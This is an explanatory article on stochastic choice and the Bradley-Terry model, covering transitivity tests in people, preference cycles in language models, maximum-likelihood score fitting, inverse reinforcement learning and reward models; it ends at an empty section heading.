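Experiments with many choices per individual gave mixed results. The inequalities held for all five people in one study, but four of the 12 birds in another violated them significantly.

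For their replication, Regenwetter and colleagues recruited 18 students without screening them. Each student made 20 choices for every pair in three sets of five gambles. The first set was Tversky's, the second had gambles that each paid $8.80 on average, and the third had goods such as coffees and film rentals as prizes. The test rejected the mixture model in only two of the 54 cases.

Both rejections came from the same student, one for each set of cash gambles. Two false rejections scattered at random over the 54 cases would fall on the same student only about one time in 26, so this student may really have been intransitive.

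In the replication's analysis, four of the 14 people with majority cycles in the pooled data fit the mixture model exactly. The misfit was significant for only two of the other ten, one of Tversky's participants and the student with the two rejections.

### What passing the test means

Passing this test is only weak evidence that a person always has a transitive ranking. In a simulation, Regenwetter and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of choice probabilities at random from outside the permitted region, and the test detected 77% of them. But many intransitive people have choice probabilities close to the region or inside it. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but chooses against each preference a third of the time, picks the preferred option in each pair with probability 2/3 and passes.

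Someone can even pass the test without ever having a transitive ranking. Suppose that half the time a person prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, and the other half they have the reverse preferences. Every choice probability is then 50%, which satisfies all the inequalities. The test can't detect the cycles because it uses only how often the person makes each choice, not which choices occur together.

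Regenwetter and colleagues did record some information about combinations of answers. They grouped each student's first answers to the ten pairs, then the second answers, and so on, and counted the cyclic triples in each group. Out of 200 triples for each student and gamble set, the total ranged from 0 to 55, and someone choosing by coin toss would average 50. For students near the top of that range, it is hard to tell a constantly changing ranking from indifference, and indifference is compatible with additivity.

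Ok and Tserenjigmid raise the different objection that a mixture of rankings can be a sensible model of a population but not of one person. They imagine a politician who, whenever asked for an opinion, acts as a committed Republican or a committed socialist with probability one half each. This politician fits the mixture model perfectly, but few people would call the behaviour rational.

They propose an index of rationality instead. For a threshold λ between 0 and 1, they count a as preferred to b if the odds of b over a are below λ, and leave the pair unranked if neither option is preferred. The index is the share of thresholds for which the resulting preferences are transitive. A Boltzmann chooser scores 1. The first advisor scores 0.5, because her preferences form a cycle whenever λ is above 1/2. Nine of the 26 people scored 1, and one of Tversky's participants scored 0.05.

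Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023), in *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability*, doubt that choices alone can settle whether preferences are transitive. In their model, an option's appeal can depend on what else is on offer, and people choose each option in proportion to its appeal. They prove that a chooser who values each option independently and likes to randomise could behave identically, under a condition that prevents an option from losing share when its own value rises. They suggest decision times or brain imaging as additional evidence. However, their proof deals with one menu at a time, so it doesn't directly address loops of choices across several menus.

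The dispute is about whether people are transitive at each moment, and additivity fails whichever side is right about the advisor. Her ranking is always transitive, but the three places have no fixed scores. If a trader made her offers on random days, she would drift around the loop like the cyclic chooser in the noisy money pump.

### How averaging breaks additivity

Most data on pairwise choice come from groups, and a group can violate additivity even if every member satisfies it. This is because a group's choice probability is the average of its members' probabilities, but its log-odds are generally not the average of their log-odds. In the following example, everyone has the same scores, and β is three times as large in the second half of the group as in the first.

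| | a over b | b over c | a over c | Additivity requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Second half | 8 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 64 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
| Whole group | 3.5 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 | 8.3 to 1 | 12.3 to 1 |

The second half chooses a over c 98% of the time, which is too close to 100% to raise the group's average much further. The group's odds for a over c are therefore too low for additivity, and the group has a curl of 0.39 even though each half has a curl of zero. A mixture of Bradley-Terry choosers is generally not a Bradley-Terry chooser.

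This group still satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. Everyone ranks the options in the same order, so p(a,c) is the largest of the three probabilities for each person and therefore on average. The averages can violate the strong condition only if people disagree about the order.

If people disagree enough, the majority choices form a cycle. Suppose three groups of equal size rank the options a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, and always follow their rankings. Two groups out of three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, so every probability around the cycle is 2/3. This is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory.

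The snack experiment contains a milder version of this. Of the 31 participants, 18 chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks, 18 chose Fruit Snacks over Reese's, and 18 chose Reese's over M&M's, which is 58.1% each time. Three equal groups of Boltzmann choosers can produce almost the same shares. If each group has a different rotation of the ranking M&M's, Fruit Snacks, Reese's, with odds of 6 to 1 between neighbours and 36 to 1 between top and bottom, the average probability of each of these three choices is 58.0%. The curl of the observed shares is 0.98, but every individual in this reconstruction has a curl of zero.

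### Different tastes or hard comparisons

Group violations can also arise if some pairs are harder to compare than others. *Is Complexity the Problem?* works out which patterns each explanation can produce. In its model, a hard comparison pushes the choice probability towards 50% without changing which option is better. The paper models differences between people as a mixture of choosers who each satisfy the strong condition.

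| p(a,b), p(b,c), p(a,c) | Hard comparisons alone | Differences between people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 84%, 58%, 61% (KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks) | possible | possible |
| 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | impossible | possible |
| 90%, 90%, 60% | possible | impossible |

Hard comparisons cannot produce the second pattern because they never reverse a majority. Differences between people cannot produce the third pattern because the triangle inequality would then require p(a,c) to be at least 80%. One person who ranks a above b above c could produce the third pattern if comparing a with c were much harder than comparing either of the other two pairs. Explaining other patterns requires both hard comparisons and differences between people.

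The paper then tests which explanation better fits the snack choices and the image comparisons. The table shows, for each explanation, the proportion of option sets where that explanation fails to fit the observed choice shares.

| Options in the set | Snacks: hard comparisons | Snacks: differences between people | Images: hard comparisons | Images: differences between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
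| 3 | 4.0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 13.0% | 0% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 26.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 0.7% |

The hypothesis of differences between people fits better than the hypothesis of hard comparisons in every row, even though it is more restrictive. For three options, it allows two thirds of all possible choice probabilities, while hard comparisons allow three quarters. The gap is proportionally wider for four and five options.

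Few of the remaining misfits in the image data are statistically significant. The paper used half the responses to find sets that seemed to violate the hypothesis and tested those sets on the other half. The tests rejected the hypothesis for one of 22,400 sets of three, 13 of 72,800 sets of four and 66 of 174,720 sets of five. These sets overlap heavily, so a few unusual comparisons could account for many of the rejections.

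For the snacks, a perfect fit is weaker evidence than it seems. All 31 people answered every question, so if each person's answers were transitive, their shares would automatically be a mixture of rankings. A few cyclic answers change little. The shares in a triple exceed the upper limit only if the number of people who answer in one cycle is greater than the number who agree with only one step of it plus twice the number who answer in the reverse cycle. The result therefore rules out widespread systematic cycling, but some comparisons may still have been harder than others.

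Better evidence for differences in taste comes from a second task in the same experiment, in which participants said ten times for each snack whether they preferred it to a 3 Musketeers bar. For both Fruit Snacks and M&M's, 26 of the 31 gave the same answer all ten times:

| Preferred to 3 Musketeers | People |
|---|---|
| Fruit Snacks but not M&M's | 9 |
| M&M's but not Fruit Snacks | 6 |
| Both | 7 |
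| Neither | 4 |

Nine people thus consistently ranked Fruit Snacks above M&M's, and six consistently did the opposite. A statistical test also rejected the hypothesis that all participants shared the same preferences (p < 0.001). The group's 58% figure for M&M's over Fruit Snacks therefore reflects disagreement between people at least as much as individual uncertainty.

### Evidence about one person

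The snack and image data provide little evidence about whether an individual satisfies additivity. The image data do not record who gave which answer. Each snack participant chose only once between the snacks in a pair, and many were so consistent in the second task that their log-odds would be hard to estimate even from repeated choices. For example, a person who chooses one snack 93% of the time would give ten identical answers in a row about half the time.

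Testing the product rule directly requires many choices from one person, on pairs where that person's choice varies. With 20 choices per pair, as in Tversky's experiment, the standard error of the curl is at least 0.77. An experimenter could detect a violation in a single triple only if the odds departed from the rule by a factor of at least four or five.

Comparing the Bradley-Terry model with Thurstone's also doesn't tell us whether log-odds add, because the two models make very similar predictions for pairs. A good fit supports the idea that options have scores, but it can't show that log-odds add rather than probits.

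In any model where the scores alone determine how often each option is chosen, a chooser should take a over b exactly as often as a over c if b and c have equal scores. This prediction is easier to test. In Tversky and Russo's experiment, prison inmates violated it when they judged which of two rectangles was larger. Rectangles b and c had equal areas but different shapes. The log-odds of choosing a were 1.73 against b and only 0.71 against c, a difference that no change of scale can remove.

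This question had a correct answer, so the inmates' tastes were irrelevant, but the inmates may still have differed in which shapes looked larger to them. If some overestimated the area of c and others underestimated it, averaging across inmates could produce the same figures, since those figures satisfy the triangle inequalities.

The lottery experiment described by He and Natenzon largely avoids this problem because the experimenters tuned b and c for each student so that the student would choose them about equally often. An additive student would then choose a equally often against both, and so would any average of additive students, but the students chose a 95% of the time against b and 78% against c. Unless the tuning was badly off for many students, at least some of them violated additivity. Choosing between a and c required a trade-off, whereas a was simply better than b.

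*Gradual pairwise comparison and stochastic choice* (Dutta, 2020) models how this can happen to someone with a fixed ranking. The person makes easy comparisons first and may run out of time or energy before finishing the hard ones. They choose the better option if they finish comparing the two, and toss a coin if they don't. In Dutta's example, lottery a pays $7,100 with probability 3/4 and $1,005 otherwise, b pays $7,000 with probability 3/4 and $1,000 otherwise, and c pays $6,650 with probability 4/5 and $490 otherwise.

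Suppose a person ranks a above b above c and always finishes comparing a with b. They finish each comparison with c only a third of the time and otherwise pick at random, so they take a over c with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, and b over c with the same probability. The cycle a over b, b over c, c over a then has probability 1 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, while the reverse cycle never occurs, so the product rule fails. The same mechanism produces the pattern 90%, 90%, 60% if the person finishes the first two comparisons 80% of the time and the third 20% of the time. The person still takes the better option in every pair more than half the time, so the majority choices reveal the true ranking even though the log-odds don't add.

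## Do language models' choices fit one score per option?

A language model can answer the same question hundreds of times without remembering its earlier answers, which removes one of the main obstacles to measuring an individual's log-odds. Researchers use this to study what models value. They ask a model to choose between many pairs of options, fit a score to each option, and treat the scores as the model's preferences. Treating them this way only makes sense if one number per option can reproduce the choices.

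Language models use the Boltzmann rule to pick words. A model computes a score for each possible next word and samples from these scores at a chosen temperature, which corresponds to 1/β. But if the possible answers are "A" and "B", the model scores these letters rather than the options they stand for, and it computes new scores for every pair. This procedure therefore doesn't guarantee that log-odds add across pairs.

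### How the choices are collected

For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only a letter. They usually asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1, and they showed every pair in both orders.

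The order of the options matters because models sometimes favour a position. Suppose that a, b and c have scores 6, 3 and 0, and that being shown first adds 4 to an option's log-odds. If c always appears before a and b, and b before a, the model chooses b over a and c over b each 73% of the time, and a over c 88% of the time. Its majority choices form a cycle even though every option has a fixed score.

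Pooling the answers from both orders removes the cycle but does not restore additivity. The model chooses a over b and b over c 63% of the time each, so additivity requires odds of about 3 to 1 for a over c, but the pooled odds are about 16 to 1. Averaging the two orders' log-odds instead of their probabilities would recover the score gaps exactly.

The scores describe a model's answers to a particular kind of question, and changing the wording can change them. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked models to choose between films. Asking which film a model preferred, liked more or found closer to its taste produced similar rankings, with average correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 in the four models they tested this way. Asking which film it would recommend to a general audience produced rankings that correlated with the others at only about 0.3.

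### Fitting a score to each outcome

Mazeika and colleagues fitted a version of Thurstone's model to the choices of 18 open-weight and five proprietary language models, giving each outcome its own average utility and its own amount of noise. They then measured how often the fitted utilities predicted a language model's majority choice on pairs left out of the fit. Accuracy was higher for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. These models were also less likely to show a cycle among three outcomes, and the probability was below 1% for the largest models.

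Mazeika and colleagues also predicted the utilities from the models' internal activations, again more accurately for larger models. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The researchers conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

The results support the claim that larger models have a more consistent order of preference, but they provide much less evidence about additivity. Accuracy at predicting the majority choice doesn't depend on the size of the majority, so a fit can be perfectly accurate even when the log-odds are far from additive. The drop in cycles among larger models is also ambiguous, because those models were more decisive, and raising β makes cycles rarer even in an additive chooser.

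The fitted model does not even require strong stochastic transitivity, because the noise differs between outcomes. Suppose a has an average utility of 1, and b and c have 0. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for a and b but 2 for c, the model's probability of choosing a is 92% against b but only 69% against c. A good fit therefore supports one average utility per outcome, but not the stronger claim that the difference between two averages determines the choice probability.

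Researchers also disagree about what order effects mean. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a car or $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. They interpret always picking "A" as a way of expressing indifference, and report that averaging over both orders made the utilities much better at predicting unseen choices.

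A fixed bias towards answering "A" would explain the same answers even if the model were not exactly indifferent, because the bias would outweigh any small difference in value. Averaging would improve the predictions in that case too. The utilities were otherwise stable for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini when the researchers changed the language, wording or option labels, or put unrelated programming text before the question.

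### Tests for cycles

In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models the kind of gambles that Tversky had used with people. They used five sets of five gambles and wrote the chances and prizes in six formats. Each model chose between the gambles in every pair 20 times per format, 10 times with the gambles in each order.

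They compared two hypotheses, weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of rankings, with an unrestricted model that allows any choice probabilities. Only 11 of the 600 comparisons gave substantial evidence against transitivity, and ten of those were against the mixture. All 11 came from versions that Meta had fine-tuned for chat or instructions, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct. About half came from the format with dollar signs and percentages, so some failures may depend on how the options were presented.

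A language model can pass these tests without having preferences about the gambles. If it always picked the gamble listed first, it would choose each option in exactly 10 of 20 answers. With uniform priors, the data would then favour the mixture over the unrestricted model by a factor of about 20, and give no evidence for or against weak stochastic transitivity.

Jee and Shaw collected 20,000 choices among 200 films from each of eight newer commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used temperature 0, where a model nearly always gives its highest-scoring answer. Between 3.8% and 12.7% of the triples they could check were cyclic. The share was higher in choices simulated from the fitted Bradley-Terry models, between 16.1% and 19.9%.

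Jee and Shaw interpret this as a sign that the choices are more coherent than the Bradley-Terry model assumes. But the simulations add random noise to every choice, while the real models gave the same answer to a repeated question at least 96% of the time on average. Additivity requires exact transitivity when all choices are certain, so even a small share of cycles is evidence against it unless the remaining randomness explains them. Some of this randomness came from the experiment, which showed each pair in a random order. The fitted scores predicted 69% to 83% of unseen choices. Neither result shows whether the log-odds add, because a temperature of 0 removes most of the variation needed to estimate them.

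Cycles also matter when developers use language models to judge other models' answers. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 in the triples where a cycle was possible. A common shortcut is to compare every system with a single baseline. Under additivity, the choice of baseline doesn't affect the ranking, but Xu and colleagues found in 2025 that it can when judges' choices are non-transitive.

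### More than one ordering?

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) test the size of choice probabilities as well as their direction. They object that Mazeika and colleagues treat inconsistent choices as noise around a single ordering, and propose that a model may switch between several orderings.

Seven open-weight models each did four tasks, with 50 items per task. They chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the more populous city, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in a task, seeing each pair in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

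To measure violations, Chawla and colleagues rank the items by Borda score, the average probability of being chosen against the others. For three items in this order, the deficit is the amount by which p(a,c) falls short of the minimum set by strong stochastic transitivity:

max( max(p(a,b), p(b,c)) − p(a,c), 0 )

If the three probabilities are 70% for a over b, 60% for b over c and 55% for a over c, the deficit is 15 points. The test statistic is the average deficit over all triples.

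Noise alone produces some deficits, so the test compares the real data with a null model. The model is a rising curve, fitted without assuming a logistic or normal shape, that predicts each choice probability from the gap between two options' Borda scores. The test simulates 1,000 datasets from this curve and counts how often the average deficit is as large as in the real data. The Borda gap approximates the unknown score gap, and the approximation works best when the scores are close together.

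With all answers pooled, the test rejected the null model in nearly every case. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The violations remained significant when Chawla and colleagues analysed each combination of wording and order separately. The median excess over the null model ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas.

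These rejections are evidence against fixed scores with independent noise that has the same distribution for every option. The null model does not cover all random utility models, although Chawla and colleagues say it does. The earlier example with unequal noise has fixed average utilities but violates the strong condition, so their test does not refute the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. A mixture of orderings is also a random utility model.

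The controls also do not rule out bias. Each fixed-order analysis covers either the questions that put the lower-numbered item first or those that put the higher-numbered item first. In both cases a preference for the first position can create violations, as in the example with scores 6, 3 and 0. Pooling the two orders prevents this, but the pooled data also combine four wordings. The published procedure draws the letters once per pair and uses them in every question about that pair, so a preference for certain letters would shift some pairs and not others.

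### Does a mixture explain the violations?

Chawla and colleagues next fit a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry choosers, each with its own scores and probability of choosing at random instead of using them. They summarise the components' weights π as an effective number of orderings, exp(−Σ π ln π). This number is 2 for two equally common orderings and about 1.4 for two with weights of 90% and 10%.

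| Chooser | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
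| Humans | 2.57 | – | – | – |

The asterisks mark four fits that converged poorly. The values close to 5 are also uncertain, because the method allows at most five components and recovered them less accurately when simulated data contained five. For DeepSeek-R1 on moral dilemmas, 4.89 could mean that five orderings are too few, or that the choices do not come from a small set of orderings at all.

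The best evidence for the mixture is its accuracy in predicting held-out answers. Chawla and colleagues left out all the answers for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives, so one set of scores often misses a real pattern. However, the study did not compare the mixture with a model that has one average utility per item and unequal noise, so the pattern could come from unequal noise rather than several orderings.

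A mixture cannot explain the violations where the fit has only one ordering, because a single Bradley-Terry chooser always satisfies the strong condition, even if it sometimes tosses a coin. Eight model-task combinations have an effective number of orderings of 1.00, yet all eight still show significant violations when wording and order are fixed. OLMo 3 on half-lives has one fitted ordering and a median excess of 7.7 points, close to the 7.8 points for DeepSeek-R1 on moral dilemmas, with nearly five fitted orderings. Such violations could come from differences in how hard the pairs are to compare, or from biases that the controls don't remove.

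Different orderings do not necessarily reflect different sets of values, even when they are well estimated. For city populations, DeepSeek-R1 ranks Denver third of the 50 cities in two components, which have a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in the most common component. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. The fits also pool the four prompt wordings, some of which include an instruction to act as a professional, so a component could reflect that instruction.

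A more familiar explanation for the human data is that they combine the choices of different people. In the largest component, which has a weight of 59%, choices tend to spare children and pregnant women, while in another, with a weight of 26%, they tend to spare doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembles that of the largest component, with a rank correlation of 0.68.

To tell whether a language model adopts one ordering at a time, we would need to know whether its answers to different pairs change together. Chawla and colleagues asked about each pair in a separate query, so their data show only how often the model gives each answer. Asking for several comparisons in one response could reveal this, but the model might then adjust its later answers to agree with its earlier ones.

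## How are values inferred from choices on this model?

If we know what a chooser did but not what it values, we can look for the scores that make its choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. For pairwise choices, this needs only a little calculus. Researchers use the same method to infer what taxi drivers value in a route and to train systems that score a language model's answers.

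### From choices to scores

Let m(x,y) be the number of times the chooser faced options x and y, and k(x,y) the number of times it took x. Set β to 1 and assume that the choices are independent. In the form used by Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, the log-likelihood of the scores is

ℓ(u) = Σ [ k(x,y) ln p(x,y) + k(y,x) ln p(y,x) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs and p(x,y) is the logistic function of u(x) − u(y). Differentiating with respect to one score gives

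∂ℓ/∂u(x) = Σ [ k(x,y) − m(x,y) p(x,y) ]

where the sum now runs over the other options y. Each term is the observed number of choices of x over y minus the number that the scores predict. If the chooser took x more often than predicted, raising u(x) makes the data more probable. At the maximum, the observed and predicted totals are equal for every option.

For a single pair, the predicted probability therefore equals the observed share. If the chooser took a in 75 of 100 choices, the estimated score difference is ln 3 = 1.10. The curvature of the log-likelihood at the maximum, m p(1−p), gives a standard error of 0.23, the same as the earlier formula. A 95% interval runs from about 0.65 to 1.55, or odds of between 1.9 to 1 and 4.7 to 1.

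With three or more options, the totals match but the individual pairs need not. Suppose that a chooser faces each of three pairs 60 times:

| Choice | Observed | Predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 45 | 43.5 |
| b over c | 40 | 38.5 |
| c over a | 12 | 10.5 |

The fitted scores are 1.55 for a, 0.58 for b and 0 for c. The chooser took a over b 1.5 more times than predicted and a over c 1.5 fewer times, so the total number of times a was chosen matches the prediction. The totals for b and c also match.

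We can find these scores with a method that Zermelo published in the 1920s, described by Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*. It works with the strengths π(x) = exp(u(x)) and repeatedly replaces each one by

W(x) / Σ [ m(x,y) / (π(x) + π(y)) ]

where W(x) is the total number of times the chooser took x. Starting from equal strengths, the first step makes them proportional to the totals, 93:55:32, or about 2.9:1.7:1. The second step gives 3.8:1.8:1, and the strengths settle at 4.7:1.8:1. When they stop changing, the observed and predicted totals are equal.

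### When the scores are finite

If the chooser took a in all 100 choices, no finite score gap is best, because a larger gap always makes the data slightly more probable. In 1957, Lester Ford gave the necessary and sufficient condition for the best scores to be finite and unique (up to the usual constant). For every way of dividing the options into two groups, the chooser must have taken some option from each group over some option from the other.

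Hunter explains the two ways this can fail. If the chooser never compared the groups, the data contain no information about the gap between them. If it always chose from the same group, each doubling of all the strengths in that group raises the likelihood, so the estimated gap grows without limit. For example, the fitted gap between tea and juice is infinite for the person who always takes a hot drink over a cold one. Bayesian methods avoid infinite estimates by using a prior that makes very large gaps improbable, but the size of the estimated gap then depends on that prior.

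The condition does not require comparing every pair. Suppose the chooser makes 100 choices between a and b, with odds of 3 to 1, and 100 between b and c, with odds of 2 to 1. The estimated gap between a and c is the sum of the other two gaps. Their squared standard errors also add, giving 0.053 + 0.045 = 0.098, or a standard error of 0.31. With 100 direct choices between a and c instead, the standard error would be 0.29, and with all 300 choices it would be 0.21.

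These sums follow the rules for electrical resistors. Han and colleagues treat the options as points in a circuit and each compared pair as a resistor. Its resistance is the squared standard error of the pair's score gap when estimated from that pair's comparisons alone. The squared standard error of the gap between any two options, using all the data, is then approximately the resistance of the whole circuit between them. The gap is therefore well estimated when many short chains of comparisons connect the two options, even if nobody compared them directly.

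### What errors add

A chooser who always takes the higher-scoring option reveals only the order of the options, however often the choices are repeated. If a Boltzmann chooser takes a over b 75% of the time and c over d 99% of the time, we can also infer that the gap between c and d (4.60 in log-odds) is about four times as large as the gap between a and b (1.10). We can infer the sizes of the gaps only because the chooser sometimes takes the lower-scoring option.

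This inference requires the noise to have the same scale for every pair. An analyst who assumed equal noise for the rectangles in Tversky and Russo's experiment would conclude that c looked larger than b by 1.02 points, although the two had equal areas and differed only in shape.

One response is to let β vary. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) replaces the constant with a function of the person's situation. But if β can take any positive value for each pair, any log-odds is consistent with any score gap of the same sign, so we can infer only the order of the scores. To learn the sizes of the gaps, the modeller has to restrict how β varies, for instance by making it depend on a few measured features of the comparison.

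### Comparing two people

Even with a constant β, choices identify only β times the score difference. Suppose Ann takes tea over coffee with odds of 3 to 1 and Ben with odds of 9 to 1. Ben's log-odds are twice Ann's. He may care twice as much about the difference, or he may care as much as she does and choose less noisily.

If we assume both people have the same scores, the difference must come from β. *Relatively Rational*, a 2024 workshop paper, uses this assumption to estimate both the scores that trainers share and how noisy the trainers are relative to each other. The assumption can be tested, because it implies that Ben's log-odds are twice Ann's for every pair. If Ben prefers tea more strongly than Ann does but is closer to indifferent between juice and water, no ratio between their values of β can fit both people's choices with one set of scores.

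When people want different things, we need another assumption to compare their scores. Suppose Ann chooses a park over a car park with odds of 3 to 1, and Ben chooses the car park with odds of 9 to 1. Adding their fitted scores favours the car park, which is right if both have the same β. But if Ben only reads the questions more carefully, the sum counts his care as strength of feeling. Another convention is to rescale each person's scores so that their best and worst options are one point apart, which makes this example a tie. We can't tell from the choices which convention is right.

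### Is the score a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also gave meaning to differences in utility, but they measured them using choices that involve gambles. In their sense, b is halfway between a and c if the chooser is indifferent between getting b for certain and a coin toss between a and c. On the score scale, b is halfway if the chooser picks a over b as often as b over c. The Boltzmann rule does not require these two midpoints to be the same.

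The person in the earlier example chooses sums of money with probability proportional to their amount, so the score is the logarithm of the amount. If this person treats a lottery like its average payout, they are equally likely to choose a certain €5 or a fair coin toss between €2 and €8, which pays €5 on average. €5 is therefore halfway between €2 and €8 on the von Neumann-Morgenstern scale. On the score scale, the midpoint is €4, because the person chooses €8 over €4 and €4 over €2 with the same odds of 2 to 1.

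The score would be a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility if every lottery's score were the probability-weighted average of its prizes' scores. Logit additivity does not imply this, because a lottery is just another option and can have any score. Many models assume it separately. For example, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) puts the expected reward in the exponent of the Boltzmann rule when an option has an uncertain outcome. An experimenter can test the assumption by estimating scores from choices between guaranteed outcomes, then checking whether their averages predict choices involving lotteries. Without such a test, scores estimated from guaranteed outcomes are a poor guide to which risks someone would accept.

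### Choosing a route

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, which assigns a score to each outcome or situation, from a sequence of actions. Assuming that the agent maximises reward exactly does little to narrow down the function, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal and so fits any data. A Boltzmann chooser with zero reward everywhere would pick all routes equally often, so behaviour that favours some routes can rule that function out.

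Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the Boltzmann rule to trajectories, which are complete sequences of situations and actions. In their model, a driver takes a route with probability proportional to exp(θ·f), where f lists the route's features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and θ gives the weight of each feature. The gradient is the average feature count of the observed routes minus the average count expected under the model. It has the same form as the gradient for pairwise choices, with miles and turns in place of the number of times the chooser took each option.

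"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested the model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route. For new trips, the model was given only the start and destination. Its most likely route matched at least 90% of the distance driven in 53.0% of cases, compared with 43.1% when drivers were assumed to take the fastest route. The feature weights describe the drivers as a group, so they may obscure differences between individual drivers.

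Another model applies the Boltzmann rule at each junction, using the reward of the best route after each turn. It scored 50.4% on the same test. The two models can differ even when all routes are equally good. Suppose one turn leads directly to the destination and the other leads to a second junction, where two routes continue. Choosing over whole routes gives each of the three routes a probability of 1/3. Choosing at junctions gives the direct route 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. Ziebart and colleagues count this against the junction model because they hold that equally good routes should be equally likely. But if the two routes through the second junction are nearly identical, like the red bus and the blue bus, the junction model's answer looks more sensible.

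The models give the same probabilities if each turn's value includes a bonus for the options it leaves open. Pitis derives the formula ln Σ exp(q) for the value of a menu. When a turn leads to two routes with the same reward, this formula adds ln 2 to their common value. The chooser then takes that turn with odds of 2 to 1 over a turn that leads to one such route, and each of the three routes has a probability of 1/3.

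### Feedback as choice

Jeon and colleagues extend the same inference to many other kinds of behaviour. The modeller specifies the options the person could have chosen and how each option maps to robot trajectories. The Boltzmann rule then gives the probability of the person's choice under each candidate reward function, and Bayes' rule updates the robot's beliefs.

| Feedback | Options | What an option stands for |
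|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | That trajectory |
| Demonstration | Every possible trajectory | That trajectory |
| Switching the robot off | Off, or doing nothing | Stopping now, or carrying on as planned |
| Spoken instruction | Everything the person could have said | The trajectories that fit the words |

The simplest case after direct comparison is a person's choice of whether to switch off a robot. Letting it continue is also evidence of what they value, because they could have stopped it. Under the rule, the log-odds of pressing the switch are the reward for stopping minus the reward for continuing, all multiplied by β.

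The inference is most likely to go wrong over the set of options, which the robot usually has to guess. If the person didn't notice the off switch, doing nothing isn't evidence about the plan. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong set can make the inference worse. Comparisons are easier to interpret than demonstrations partly because the experimenter knows both options.

### Reward models for text

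Developers of language models rely heavily on comparisons, in which people see two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, usually a neural network, that gives each response a score. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the standard version, in which the probability of preferring response y to response z for prompt x is the logistic function of the difference between their scores, r(x,y) − r(x,z). Training maximises the same likelihood as before, but it adjusts the network's parameters instead of a separate score for each response, so the model can also score responses that nobody has judged.

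Since people compare only responses to the same prompt, the data fix the scores only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every answer about cooking, but not to those about law, would not change any predicted choice. A recipe can therefore score higher than a legal answer even if people don't like it more.

If people judge each pair only once, the data give no error rate for any single pair. The network has to infer the size of a gap from disagreements about similar responses, so its distances depend on which responses it treats as similar. *Reward Models*, a set of Stanford course slides, reports that annotators for Meta's Llama 2 also recorded how much the two responses differed in quality. Training then required a larger score gap when the difference was clear. These ratings add evidence about distance that the choices alone don't contain.

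The distances between scores matter because developers next train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. According to Raheja and Pochhi, training ideally gives each response a probability equal to its original probability times exp(r/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one, where r is the response's score and τ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose people prefer one response to another three times in four, so their scores differ by 1.10. With τ = 0.1, training multiplies the odds between these responses by 3 to the power of 10, or about 59,000. An inference that got the order right but doubled the gap would square this factor.

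### Estimating β

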